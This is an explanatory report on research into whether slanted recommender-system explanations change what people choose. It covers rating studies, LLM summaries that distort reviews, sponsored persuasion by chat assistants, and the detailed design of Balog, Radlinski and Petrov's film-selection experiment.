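# Do Slanted Explanations Change What People Pick From a Recommender?

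## What is being measured

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each person from a catalogue too large to read through. Online shops, film and music services and social networks use recommender systems, and many add a line or two explaining why the person might like an item. Most research on these explanations asks people what they think of them. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers deliberately slant the explanation for one item and count what people then pick.

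Suppose a film service offers a user three films she has not seen: a courtroom drama, a heist comedy and a ghost story. Each comes with a title, a poster and a plot summary. Under both the drama and the comedy, the service also lists two things past viewers liked and two they disliked. Under the ghost story, it lists four things viewers liked and no dislikes. The service's scores rank the drama highest for her, but she picks the ghost story. Did the lists change her choice, or would she have picked the ghost story anyway?

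Testing whether flattering text changes what people pick requires many choices, with chance deciding which film gets the flattering text. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (Balog, Radlinski and Petrov, 2023) bases its experiment on this idea. The text beneath a film is its *explanation*. A *slant* is a deliberate tilt of that text toward the film's good or bad points, and a *neutral explanation* gives two of each.

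### How the software ranks items

Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the basic task as a function. For every user *u* and item *i*, the function *f*(*u*, *i*) gives a number, the estimated worth of that item to that user. The system recommends the item with the highest number, or the *N* highest as a ranked list. The hard part is finding *f*. One classic method, which the GroupLens news recommender used in 1994, looks for people whose past opinions match the user's and copies their opinions of items that the user has not tried. Castells and Jannach illustrate the problem with a small table of ratings:

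| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | ? | ? |
| User 2 | | 4 | 3 | | 5 |
| User 3 | | 1 | 3 | 1 | |
| User 4 | 4 | | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User 5 | 3 | | 3 | 2 | |

User 1 has not rated items 4 and 5. User 2 agrees with user 1 on the two items they have both rated, and gave item 5 a five. User 5 also agrees with user 1 on every shared item, and gave item 4 a two. A method that copies from like-minded users will therefore rank item 5 well above item 4 for user 1, even though the table doesn't describe either item. Newer systems rely more on views and purchases than on ratings. That evidence can be noisier because people sometimes buy things they end up disliking.

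The resulting number is a guess, whatever the data. The *predicted favourite* is the item in a set with the highest guess, and a *non-preferred pick* is a choice of anything else. The label can mislead, because the person choosing may well know her own taste better than the software can estimate it. A single non-preferred pick therefore means very little, so researchers compare rates. Say that 50 people in 100 pick the drama when every film has neutral text, and 40 in 100 pick it when the ghost story's text is slanted. The drama's *selection share* has dropped by ten percentage points, or by a fifth in relative terms, and non-preferred picks have risen from 50 to 60 in 100.

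### How an item was chosen, and why it may appeal

User 1's software could give the honest reason for suggesting item 5, which is that people with similar ratings liked it, or it could display something else, such as a remark about the plot. Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, define an explanation as an honest account of the mechanism that produced the suggestion. They define a justification as a plausible reason why the user may be interested, which need not be connected to the mechanism. In the examples given by Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, a line that cites the user's purchase history is an account of the mechanism, while a line that recommends a film because it won a documentary award is a justification.

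The strict kind of explanation makes a claim about the software that anyone with access to it can check. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) explain why a system ranks one item above another by giving a short list of things in the user's history without which, they claim, the order would flip. Deleting those entries and rerunning the recommender tests the claim. They also remark that recent work has mostly moved toward methods decoupled from the algorithm's logic.

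In *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) defend explanations that describe an item without saying how the system chose it, such as "it is a funny comedy". They argue that to explain can also mean to make something clear by describing it, and that this description may help a user decide even if the system found the film by matching her ratings with other people's. The slanted texts in the film experiment are of this kind. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov state that they do not aim to explain why the system recommended an item.

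Many researchers use the two words interchangeably, and from here on *explanation* covers both kinds. But the distinction matters for slant, because whoever writes a justification decides which facts about the item to include, and can slant it through that choice alone. Each of the ghost story's four good points may be a fair summary of what some viewers thought, but the justification is slanted because it leaves out the viewers who were bored.

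### Moving people and helping them

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven possible goals for an explanation. Other researchers have widely adopted the list, and Balog and Radlinski collected ways to measure each goal, some by observing users and some by asking users how much they agree with a statement.

| Goal | What the text should do | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | Users agree that they can see what the recommendation rests on |
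| Scrutability | Let users tell the system that it is wrong | Users agree that they could give feedback on how well it read their tastes |
| Trust | Raise confidence in the system | Users agree that the text helps them trust the recommendation |
| Effectiveness | Help users choose well | Change in a user's rating from before trying the item to after |
| Persuasiveness | Get users to try or buy | Share of users who click through |
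| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | Time spent rating the item or reading the text |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | Users agree that picking would be easier |

For slanted explanations, the key measures are effectiveness and persuasiveness. In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2017) selected 217 studies from 1,209 papers and note that explanations can help people make better decisions or push them toward a particular choice. Bilgic and Mooney (2005) made the same distinction earlier in *Explaining Recommendations*, calling the two goals satisfaction and promotion.

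Tintarev and Masthoff's test of effectiveness has three steps. The user rates the item from the explanation alone, tries it, then rates it again. If the explanation gave a fair idea of the item, the two ratings should be close. In *The Effectiveness of Personalized Movie Explanations* (2008), Tintarev and Masthoff say that persuasion concerns only the first rating. The direction of the gap matters too. A text that makes people overrate an item leads them to choose things they will not enjoy, and one that makes them underrate it leads them to miss things they would have enjoyed. Plain averages can hide both errors. If one person overrates a film by two points and another underrates it by two, the average gap is zero although the text misled both. In their later paper, Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the size of the gap without its sign.

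The traveller rates films on a scale from 1 to 7. After reading neutral texts, she expects to give the drama a 5 and the ghost story a 4, so she picks the drama. If she watched both, she would give the drama a 6 and the ghost story a 3, so each expectation is off by one point. When the four good points replace the neutral text for the ghost story, she expects to give it a 6 and picks it, but she rates it 3 after watching it. The new text is more persuasive because it changed her choice to the ghost story, but less effective because the error in her expectation of that film grew from one point to three.

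A slanted explanation can also lead her to a better choice. If the ghost story had been a film she would end up rating at 7, the same slant would have cut the error from three points to one and sent her to the best film of the three. A tally of picks would be identical in both cases, so it can't show whether the slant did harm. Persuasion isn't always intended to work against the user, either. Halimeh and colleagues openly try to persuade people to buy greener coffee and book greener hotels. Some designers now score informing and persuading separately. In *Explainable Recommendation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2025), a language model scores each explanation from 1 to 3 for how much it helps the user learn about the item, and gives a separate score for how much it makes the user want to buy.

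### Three things called bias

A phrase like "biased recommendations" can refer to a ranking, to a text or to a motive.

A ranking can favour an item. Castells and Jannach point out that the ranking formula, *f*, need not measure only an item's value to the consumer. An operator can include its own profit in the formula, and working systems commonly apply marketing rules after the algorithm sorts the items. This kind of bias affects where the shopper sees an item on the page, or whether it appears at all.

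A text can favour an item without changing the ranking, as the slanted text does in the film example. Without the slant, the same three films would still be on the screen with the same scores.

A seller can also have a motive for influencing the choice that the user does not see. This motive may affect the ranking, the text, or both. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, argue that chat assistants make it unusually hard to spot. On an ordinary results page, a shopper can scroll past the sponsored entries or install an ad blocker. In a chat, one language model answers the question, selects the products and makes the case for them, so there is no separate advertisement to skip.

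The three biases can occur separately. A shop can sell the first slot in a list and still describe the product in neutral words. Salvi and colleagues included a condition that placed sponsored books at the front of the display with their original descriptions, and another in which the assistant was also instructed to persuade people to choose them. In the film experiment, nothing was being sold, and the film to slant was picked at random. The *promoted item*, the one that the explanation or the assistant is set up to favour, can therefore be a sponsor's product or a randomly chosen film. Which of the three biases the researchers changed matters in every experiment, because if a product moves up the page and gets warmer wording at the same time, a rise in its selection share could come from either change.

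### Known to whom?

The ambiguity in "known to be biased" matters just as much, because the phrase leaves open who knows. In the film case, the experimenter knows which film has the slant, its direction and its strength because she put it there, and she can compare the slanted text with a neutral version. The traveller knows none of this; she sees four good points and may wonder whether any bad ones were left out.

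For users to know about the bias, there must be *disclosure*, which means telling them, before or while they choose, that some items are being promoted. Salvi and colleagues tested choices with and without disclosure. In one condition, participants read a warning that the chatbot would promote certain products, and the promoted books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other conditions, participants received no such notice and learned of the promotion only after choosing.

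An experiment that hides its slant can show whether slanted wording influences people who have no particular reason to be on guard, but not whether they would resist it once warned. Researchers often hide the slant deliberately because people who know a study's purpose may change what they do. Halimeh and colleagues told participants at the start that the study was about making decisions with recommendations. They left sustainability out of that introduction to avoid drawing attention to it in advance, although most participants then read about it in the explanations.

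On a live commercial service, the problem can be worse than in either of these cases, because an outside researcher may not know what the operator has set the system to favour. Salvi and colleagues make this point about chat assistants, which are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs.

### Four kinds of outcome

The mildest way to measure the effect of a slanted explanation is to ask for a *rating*, such as how much someone thinks they would like a film, from 1 to 7. Sometimes the same person rates an item before and after reading the explanation, and the change is the measure of persuasion.

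A *stated intention* is what a person says they would do, rather than what they say they like. Balog and Radlinski asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how far an explanation "makes me want to watch this movie", and separately asked whether they would watch it. A person can say yes to every film on the list without having to watch any of them.

In a *hypothetical selection*, a participant must choose one item from a set but does not receive it. The film experiment asked participants to imagine that they were travelling and had been offered a free rental. Halimeh and colleagues asked people to pick, from four coffees or four hotels, the one that appealed most and that they would consider buying or booking in real life.

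In a *selection with real consequences*, people receive what they chose. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, frequent e-book readers picked one title from a real catalogue to receive after the study. They could then keep the book or take one dollar instead, which gives a rough check on whether they wanted it. This is still not quite the same as shopping, because participants didn't spend their own money on the book.

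Selections are closer to behaviour than ratings or intentions because using a recommender mostly means choosing one item over others. Ratings can change a lot without changing that choice. If a slant raises the traveller's expectation of the ghost story from 2 to 4 while the drama stands at 5, a rating study records a large effect, but she still watches the drama. A slant too small for most rating scales to register is enough to change her choice when the two films stand at 5 and 4.9. The influence of a text on picks therefore depends on the alternatives, which a study that shows one item at a time leaves out.

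Each pick provides little information, so a study that counts picks needs many participants. Halimeh and colleagues record a 1 if the person took a greener item and a 0 if not. They calculated that they needed roughly 65 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in greener picks from 50% to about 71%, which is a big effect. Detecting smaller shifts takes far more people.

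## Studies that record ratings and intentions instead of choices

Researchers were using rating scales to measure how much explanations influence people more than twenty years before Balog, Radlinski and Petrov counted picks. In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl tested 21 ways of explaining a film recommendation by asking people how likely they would be to see the film. Sharma and Cosley (2013) report in *Do Social Explanations Work?* that a bar chart of the ratings that people with similar tastes had given the film scored highest.

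People may give a high score on that question because the chart helps them recognise films they would enjoy, or because it makes almost any film look good. A single rating, taken before they have seen the film, can't distinguish between the two.

### Rating an item twice

Bilgic and Mooney, whose 2005 paper distinguished promotion from satisfaction, added a second rating, as Tintarev and Masthoff's test of effectiveness also does. In their version, fuller information about a book stood in for reading the book itself. The measure is the difference between the two ratings:

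*d* = *E* − *A*

Here *E* is the rating the reader gives based on the explanation, and *A* is the rating she gives after seeing the fuller information. A positive *d* means she expected too much of the book, and a negative *d* means she expected too little.

Suppose five readers rate the same novel on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rates it from a bar chart of other readers' ratings, then from a list of keywords about its content, and finally after reading about it at length. The numbers are invented:

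| Reader | *A*, after full information | *E* from bar chart | *d* | *E* from keywords | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 4.2 | +0.8 | 3.4 | 0 |

After seeing the bar chart, readers overrate the novel by 0.8 points on average, while their errors after seeing the keywords cancel out. The chart also distinguishes poorly between readers. Four of the five give the novel a 4 after seeing the chart, although their later ratings range from 2 to 5. The correlation between *E* and *A* is about 0.29 for the chart and 0.62 for the keywords, where 1 means a perfect positive linear relation and 0 means no linear relation.

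For choices, the correlation often matters more than the average gap. If an explanation style added exactly one point to readers' expected rating of every book, the average gap would be +1 and the correlation would be 1. Readers would expect too much of every book, but they would still rank the books correctly and pick the same one.

Bilgic and Mooney's results cast doubt on the bar chart that did best in the 2000 study. According to Gedikli and colleagues' summary, explanations based on the ratings of similar users were good at promoting items but made it harder to judge an item's true quality. Bilgic and Mooney proposed keyword explanations as a remedy. The bar chart was also based on similar users' ratings, and the 2000 study asked people how likely they were to see a film, so the chart may have scored well because it oversold the films.

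Gedikli, Jannach and Ge later compared ten kinds of explanation in *How Should I Explain?* (2014), scoring them on persuasiveness, effectiveness, speed, satisfaction and perceived transparency. Tag clouds, which display an item's keywords in different sizes, did well on satisfaction and perceived transparency but took more effort to read.

### Hearing the music days later

Reading about a book is a weak substitute for reading it. A second rating given right after the first may also be influenced by it. Sharma and Cosley addressed both problems by switching to music, because a person can listen to a song in three minutes but needs two hours to watch a film.

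The participants in one study were 237 people from a university's pools of experimental subjects, with an average age of 20.5. A web application collected the musicians whom each participant's Facebook friends had Liked, and the participant marked at least 30 whom she didn't know. The application then showed her each artist's name and picture with one line about who else liked the artist, chosen at random from five kinds. She rated from 0 to 10 how likely she was to check the artist out.

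| Line shown with the artist | Number of ratings | Mean likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| How many Facebook users like the artist | 1,191 | 2.36 |
| How many of her friends do | 1,203 | 2.12 |
| The name of a random friend who does | 1,225 | 2.08 |
| The name of a close friend who does | 434 | 2.52 |
| A close friend's name and the number of friends | 405 | 2.71 |

All of these lines were true, but an operator that wanted to promote an artist could still pick the most flattering one, which is a mild form of slant. The widest gap in the table is 0.63 points on an eleven-point scale, roughly a quarter of the typical spread between ratings. The gap is statistically reliable, but even with the best line, the average participant was unlikely to look the artist up. Sharma and Cosley conclude that people's own expectations of the music mattered more than the explanations did.

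Part of that gap may come from which artists were shown rather than from the wording. When no close friend had Liked an artist, the application skipped the artist instead of showing a different line, so the two close-friend rows have about a third as many ratings as the others. The artists left in those rows had all been Liked by a close friend, and they may have suited the participant better from the start.

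Participants' comments also suggest that the same kind of line pushed different people in opposite directions, which the averages hide. A friend's name helped when the participant trusted that friend's taste in music, but put her off when she didn't know the friend's taste or thought it was bad.

At least three days later, and 5.2 days later on average, 175 participants completed a second phase. They heard the three most popular songs by artists drawn at random from their first session, with no explanation on the screen, and rated how much they liked them. The differences between the five kinds of explanation had disappeared. How likely people had been to check out an artist also correlated little with how much they liked the music. Sharma and Cosley take this to mean that the explanations were persuasive but not very informative, and that they may mislead people.

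The evidence supports "not very informative" better than "lead people astray". Bilgic and Mooney asked for the same judgement twice, so they could subtract one rating from the other. Sharma and Cosley asked two different questions, and a person may expect to like a singer without planning to look her up. Every artist also came with a social explanation. The two ratings might have matched just as poorly without one, since a name and a photograph give people little to go on. Testing this would have required a group that saw no explanation.

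### Preferring text without drawbacks

*Tell Me the Good Stuff* (Ahmad, Hellgren and Said, 2025) tested explanations that were more like the slanted film texts. One-sided explanations listed three attractive features of a film, while two-sided explanations listed two attractive features and one mild drawback, such as violence or slow pacing. Each of the 129 participants saw posters for eight popular films, four with each kind of explanation, and rated four statements about each explanation from 1 to 5.

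The one-sided texts scored higher on all four measures, by 0.26 to 0.36 points, which are small to medium effects. On satisfaction, for example, they averaged 3.38 against 3.02.

The result for effectiveness is the most revealing. Participants agreed more strongly that the text gave them enough information to assess the film when it mentioned no drawbacks (3.44 against 3.18), even though both versions contained three features. Bilgic and Mooney's method would have compared that impression with a later rating of the film. Ahmad and colleagues didn't collect one, so they measured only perceived effectiveness, and a text that misleads people could score well on that measure.

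The study is also less directly about persuasion because participants were told to judge the explanation's style and clarity and to ignore both the film and their own tastes. Some reacted to the film anyway. One wrote that when a text ended with a negative, "instantly I check out and don't really want to watch it". The drawback always came last, after the word "however", so its position may have contributed to such reactions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and add that familiarity with such popular films may have affected the answers. Putting the drawback first for half of the participants would have shown how much the order mattered.

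The preference for one-sided text also does not seem to hold everywhere. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which people liked two-sided explanations of hotels, and a restaurant study that found no significant difference. A bad hotel costs more than a bad film, so people may be more willing to hear about its drawbacks. Experiments in 2026 found that even explanations people rate more highly can leave their choices unchanged.

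### What "32% more likely to buy" compares

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, asked people about purchases after they read either a customer's review or a language model's summary of it. According to the abstract, people are 32% more likely to purchase a product after reading the summary than after reading the original review. UC San Diego, the researchers' university, opens its press release, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, with the same figure.

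The percentages behind the "32% more likely" claim appear in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. Participants said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and in 52.3% after reading an original review. The gap is about 31 percentage points, or 32 if both figures are rounded first, but the relative increase is 60%. The claim understates the effect because it presents a gap in percentage points as a relative change.

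The phrase is also too strong. UC San Diego and Live Science both report that 70 people said whether they would buy products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Their answers are stated intentions in this report's terms, and neither account mentions anyone paying for or receiving a product.

The choice of summaries matters even more. Alessa and colleagues explain in a reply to a reviewer that the experiment used summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The model introduced the slant, but the researchers selected the cases, and the university's release calls the changes extreme. The 84% therefore applies to summaries that misrepresented the review in the product's favour, not to AI summaries in general.

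For an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, the researchers had a language model label each review and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted how often the two labels differed. Across 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, each of the four models tested turned a neutral or negative review positive in only about 4% of its summaries. The most common change was from positive to neutral, in 6% to 21% of summaries depending on the model. The published paper covers more models and puts changes of every kind at about 26%, but changes toward praise are not the typical case there either. Some of the apparent changes may be labelling errors, since the labels matched customers' star ratings for only 92% of the reviews in a separate check. A shopper who reads an ordinary AI summary may well be no keener to buy than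 one who reads the review.

That earlier version contained no experiment on people, and a reviewer of a later draft called this its biggest problem. The purchase experiment was a response to that criticism. It shows that a badly distorted summary can change what people say they would buy, but not which feature of the summary causes the change, since a summary is shorter and tidier than a review as well as more positive. Comparing the flipped summaries with summaries that kept the reviewer's verdict would have isolated the effect of the slant.

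Alessa and colleagues report a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the difference between the two groups of answers. With those percentages and groups of equal size, this implies close to 700 answers, or about ten from each person. The test treats all the answers as independent, but someone who says yes to a headset is probably more likely than average to say yes to a radio. The statistic therefore overstates the strength of the evidence, though a gap of 31 points would very likely still be significant after correcting for this.

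Participants also said how much they would pay, and the distorted summaries raised that figure by only 4.5%. Both results can be true, because a yes-or-no question can make a modest persuasive effect look very big. A shopper who thinks a $40 headset is worth $39 says no, but she says yes if her valuation rises by 4.5%, to about $40.75. If many people value a product at close to its price, a small change in their valuations produces a large change in the share who would buy it.

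### One item at a time

Rating studies can detect when an explanation puts people off something they would have liked, which a count of picks would miss. In the film experiment, the traveller never watches the two films she turns down, so nobody learns whether one of them would have been her favourite. Sharma and Cosley randomly chose which artists people heard, including artists they had shown no interest in, so the study could find music that people liked even though the explanation hadn't interested them. To judge whether an explanation misleads people into thinking an item is better or worse than it is, ratings from before and after they try the item are better evidence than a choice.

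Studies that record ratings and intentions are much weaker evidence about what people will pick, because participants judge each item alone. For example, 100 shoppers might each need one headset from a shop that sells three models. If they answered as participants did in the purchase experiment, they would say yes 156 times after reading the original reviews (52 per model) and 252 times after reading distorted summaries of all three. The shop would sell 100 headsets either way, and each model might keep its third of the market. If only one model had a distorted summary, it would probably gain sales from the others, but how many would depend on how strongly shoppers preferred its rivals, which separate yes-or-no answers cannot show.

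Participants also didn't have to act on their ratings. Sharma and Cosley compare their likelihood ratings to clicks and their listening ratings to purchases, but the researchers decided which artists people heard. A participant may never have looked up an artist she rated 9, and hearing a friend play a song may have led her to look up one she rated 2.

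## How the slanted-explanation selection task works

Balog and colleagues show people three films at once and ask them to pick one. In Stage 1 of the experiment, each participant marks which of 400 films she has seen and how much she liked them, and software then ranks the films she hasn't seen. In Stage 2, she makes 12 choices, each between a film from the top of her ranking, one from the middle and one from further down. The researchers vary the text beneath the films.

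The participants were 129 paid contractors in the United States, all native English speakers. About 63% were women, and about 62% were between 25 and 44.

### Building the pool of films

The pool has to include films that participants have seen, so the software can learn their tastes, and films they haven't, so it has something to recommend. Balog and colleagues started with the 150 films with the most ratings on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They then added 250 more by picking one random film for each of ten genres in every year from 1992 to 2016. If no film fitted a genre and year, they drew any film from that year. The MovieLens dataset holds 25 million ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users, according to GroupLens' *ml 25m README* (2019).

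The good and bad points come from Amazon customers' reviews, and each film needed at least 100 reviews. Ni's *Amazon Review Data (2018)* lists nearly 8.8 million in the "Movies and TV" category. Amazon and MovieLens number their films differently, so Balog and colleagues used a mapping between the two catalogues that Zemlyanskiy, Gandhe and colleagues (2021) released with *DOCENT*. A wrong match would show one film's good and bad points under another film's poster. A manual check of 200 random matches found 97% correct, but the film experiment used a second version of the mapping, so that figure is only a rough guide to the second version's accuracy.

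Participants say whether they have seen each of the 400 films and, if so, whether they disliked it, felt neutral about it or liked it. They took 41 seconds on average for every five films, or about 55 minutes for all 400. The 12 choices in Stage 2 took less than nine minutes.

### Ranking the unseen films

Stage 2 never includes films that a participant has already seen. Balog and colleagues based this rule on a 2020 study by Balog and Radlinski, in which people scored explanations substantially differently if they had already seen the film. A participant who knows a film can ignore the text and go by memory. She might also turn down a film she loves because she watched it last month, and her choice would then look like a non-preferred pick.

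Three algorithms rank the remaining films. All three learn from patterns in many people's ratings and ignore the plot and cast:

- Item-based nearest neighbours scores an unseen film by how the participant rated similar films. Two films are similar if the same people tend to rate them alike.
- Weighted regularised matrix factorisation describes each person and each film with a short list of numbers learned from the ratings. If *p* is the person's list and *q* is the film's, the score is *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … over the whole list.
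- The sparse linear method learns a weight for each pair of films, with most weights at zero. An unseen film's score is the sum of the weights that link it to films the participant liked.

Balog and colleagues do not specify how to turn the three answers from Stage 1 into ratings, so a researcher rebuilding the experiment would also have to choose a conversion. An obvious choice is the one in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019), where a dislike equals one star, a neutral answer three and a like five.

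The 2023 paper says it chose these algorithms because they did best in that earlier user study, but this is only partly right. The 2019 user study tested nearest neighbours and a version of the sparse linear method on people. Matrix factorisation appeared only in a separate test on stored ratings, where it came a close second to the sparse linear method. In the user study, a plain list of the most popular films beat both personalised methods on a measure of how well each method placed liked films near the top. For the top five films, popularity scored 0.72 out of 1, the sparse linear method 0.62 and nearest neighbours 0.45. These results made it worth checking whether participants would pick their predicted favourites most often without seeing an explanation, and the 2023 design includes tasks that check this.

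Balog and colleagues expected the three algorithms to do better together than any one of them alone. They combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it. Here the algorithms are the voters and the films are the candidates. With four films, a first place is worth three points and a last place nothing. In this invented example, the three algorithms disagree about which film is best:

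| Film | Nearest neighbours | Matrix factorisation | Sparse linear method | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtroom drama | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Heist comedy | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 |
| Ghost story | 3rd | 1st | 4th | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 |
| Western | 4th | 4th | 1st | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 |

The drama wins although no algorithm puts it first. Counting positions also avoids comparing the algorithms' raw scores, which may not be on the same scale. But the count ignores margins, so a film that barely beats the next one gets the same extra point as a film that beats it easily.

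### From one ranking to 12 sets of three

Let *U* be the number of films in the participant's ranking, with film 1 at the top. The list splits into three buckets of roughly equal size: A for the highest-ranked films, B for the middle and C for the lowest. The bucket size *s* is *U*/3, rounded down. Set number *i*, for *i* from 1 to 12, then contains these three films:

film *i* from A, film *s* + *i* from B, film 2*s* + *i* from C

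For someone with 300 unseen films, *s* is 100, and the sets look like this:

| Set | Film from A | Film from B | Film from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 201 |
| 2 | 2 | 102 | 202 |
| 3 | 3 | 103 | 203 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 12 | 12 | 112 | 212 |

The film from A is always the predicted favourite. Neighbouring films in a set are 100 places apart, and no film appears twice, so a participant never sees the same film with two different texts.

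The rule doesn't quite put the three films as far apart as possible, though Balog and colleagues say it does. Sets made of films *i*, 144 + *i* and 288 + *i* would have put them 144 places apart and reached the bottom of the list. Under the published rule, this participant never sees the 88 films ranked 213 to 300. The film from C is about two-thirds of the way down her list, and she may well like it.

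The distance also depends on how many films a person has seen. Balog and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 36 unseen films, because the task uses 12 sets of three. A participant with exactly 36 would be shown all of them, and the films in each set would be only 12 places apart. Someone who has seen many films may therefore choose between films ranked closer together than someone who has seen few.

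The study randomly assigns the sets to the 12 tasks. If set 1 always went with the same task, that task would always contain the participant's top-ranked film, making it hard to separate that film's appeal from the effect of the text.

### Taking good and bad points from reviews

For each film, crowd workers received ten favourable reviews (four or five stars) and ten unfavourable ones (one or two stars). They looked for short phrases to complete the sentence "This movie may be liked because it is/has/contains", or the same sentence with "disliked". Answers were typically one to five words long, such as "action-packed" or "quite corny and unrealistic". Balog and colleagues wanted good phrases more than a complete list of what reviewers had mentioned.

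The workers collected 9,635 phrases. Software tidied them and removed those that were too long or that repeated part of another phrase, leaving 7,414. The researchers then reviewed these by hand and kept 5,948, or about 15 per film. They cut harsh or offensive language, remarks about the price or delivery, and verdicts such as "excellent" and "terrible", which don't describe the film. They also removed near-duplicates and slightly reworded some phrases. After this, 31 films no longer had at least four good and four bad points, which left at most 369 that could be recommended to participants in Stage 2.

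The slant therefore comes from selecting among points that real reviewers made. The hand filtering removed the harshest wording, so the negative texts are probably gentler than the reviews they are based on.

Every explanation contains four points, and the slant depends on how many of them are good. The phrases below are invented for the traveller's ghost story:

| Slant | Good points | Bad points | Example |
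|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive | 4 | 0 | tense; clever twist; superb lead; eerie old house |
| Mildly positive | 3 | 1 | tense; clever twist; superb lead; slow start |
| Neutral | 2 | 2 | tense; clever twist; slow start; weak ending |
| Mildly negative | 1 | 3 | tense; slow start; weak ending; dull dialogue |
| Strongly negative | 0 | 4 | slow start; weak ending; dull dialogue; cheap effects |

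Slanted and neutral texts both have four points, because a film might otherwise gain picks for having a longer text. But the scale counts points without weighing them, so a text with two mild compliments and two serious complaints is still "neutral".

A neutral text doesn't necessarily reflect a film's reviews overall, because the workers saw ten good and ten bad reviews however popular the film was. If nine in ten reviewers loved a film, a text with two good and two bad points makes it look worse than its reviews do, and one with four good points may give a fairer picture.

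Balog and colleagues do not describe how they chose four points when a film had more, or which good points they kept when the number fell from four to two. The example above swaps one phrase at a time and keeps the rest. This would be a sensible rule for a replication because neighbouring versions would then differ by a single point.

The recommendations are personal, but everyone who sees the same film in the same task gets the same explanation. If software had tailored the explanations to each participant, some might have picked a film because its explanation mentioned their favourite actor, and the researchers could not have separated that from the effect of the slant.

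### A list or a paragraph

The points appear in one of two formats. In the list format, each good point has a thumbs-up icon and each bad point has a thumbs-down. The fluent format turns the same points into one or two sentences. Two examples from the paper use a neutral and a mildly negative mix:

| Mix | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 good, 2 bad | "funny, silly, sweet"; "awesome comedy" | "a few little laughs but not enough"; "lackluster direction" |
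| 1 good, 3 bad | "suspenseful" | "a bad remake"; "predictable"; "low budget effects" |

The fluent version of the first example begins "This movie is said to be funny, silly, sweet, and an awesome comedy". Its second sentence starts with "However" and attributes the two complaints to other viewers. The fluent version of the second example is a single sentence, with the praise before the word "but" and all three complaints after it.

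Balog and colleagues generated the fluent texts with PaLM, a Google language model, using the version with 62 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used a separate prompt for each mix of good and bad points, each with three handwritten examples of the task.

The thumbs and the sentences start from the same points, so the researchers can compare the two formats directly. The match isn't perfect, because the sentences add phrases such as "is said to be", which may soften a point. A reader can also count the good and bad points at a glance with the thumbs, but has to read through the sentences to count them.

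### The 12 tasks

Each participant completes every task in the table once, in random order:

| Task | Format | Text under the films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | No explanations |
| 3 | List | All three neutral |
| 4 | Fluent | All three neutral |
| 5 | List | One film with 3 good and 1 bad, two neutral |
| 6 | Fluent | One film with 3 good and 1 bad, two neutral |
| 7 | List | One film with 1 good and 3 bad, two neutral |
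| 8 | Fluent | One film with 1 good and 3 bad, two neutral |
| 9 | List | One film with 4 good, two neutral |
| 10 | Fluent | One film with 4 good, two neutral |
| 11 | List | One film with 4 bad, two neutral |
| 12 | Fluent | One film with 4 bad, two neutral |

Tasks 1 and 2 are identical apart from the films, so there are 11 distinct conditions. The repetition doubles the number of picks made without explanations and gives a steadier estimate of what people choose from the title, poster and plot alone.

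In each of tasks 5 to 12, the computer randomly picks which of the three films gets a slanted explanation. A participant might see four good points under her predicted favourite in one task and four bad points under a film from C in the next. With 129 participants, the A, B and C films should each get the slanted explanation about 43 times per task. The researchers can therefore study both slants that support the ranking and slants that work against it.

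The other two films have neutral explanations so that only the slant sets the ghost story's explanation apart. If the ghost story alone had an explanation, a participant might pick it because the extra text drew her attention. Tasks with three neutral explanations provide the comparison.

Every participant does all 12 tasks, so people with unusual tastes can't end up mostly in one condition by chance. But each participant also sees many slanted texts in a row, and after a few tasks may notice that one film often has a different mix of thumbs. Putting the tasks in random order spreads any such suspicion across the conditions instead of concentrating it in the ones in the later rows of the table.

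### Which film and which point come first

People may favour the film they see first, so the three films appear in random order on the screen. The order of the points could matter too, a problem that the 2025 study by Ahmad and colleagues left open. Balog and colleagues balanced the order in tasks 3 to 8 with two alternating patterns:

| Pattern | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 | Task 8 |
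|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bad first | Good first | Good first | Bad first | Bad first | Good first |
| Second | Good first | Bad first | Bad first | Good first | Good first | Bad first |

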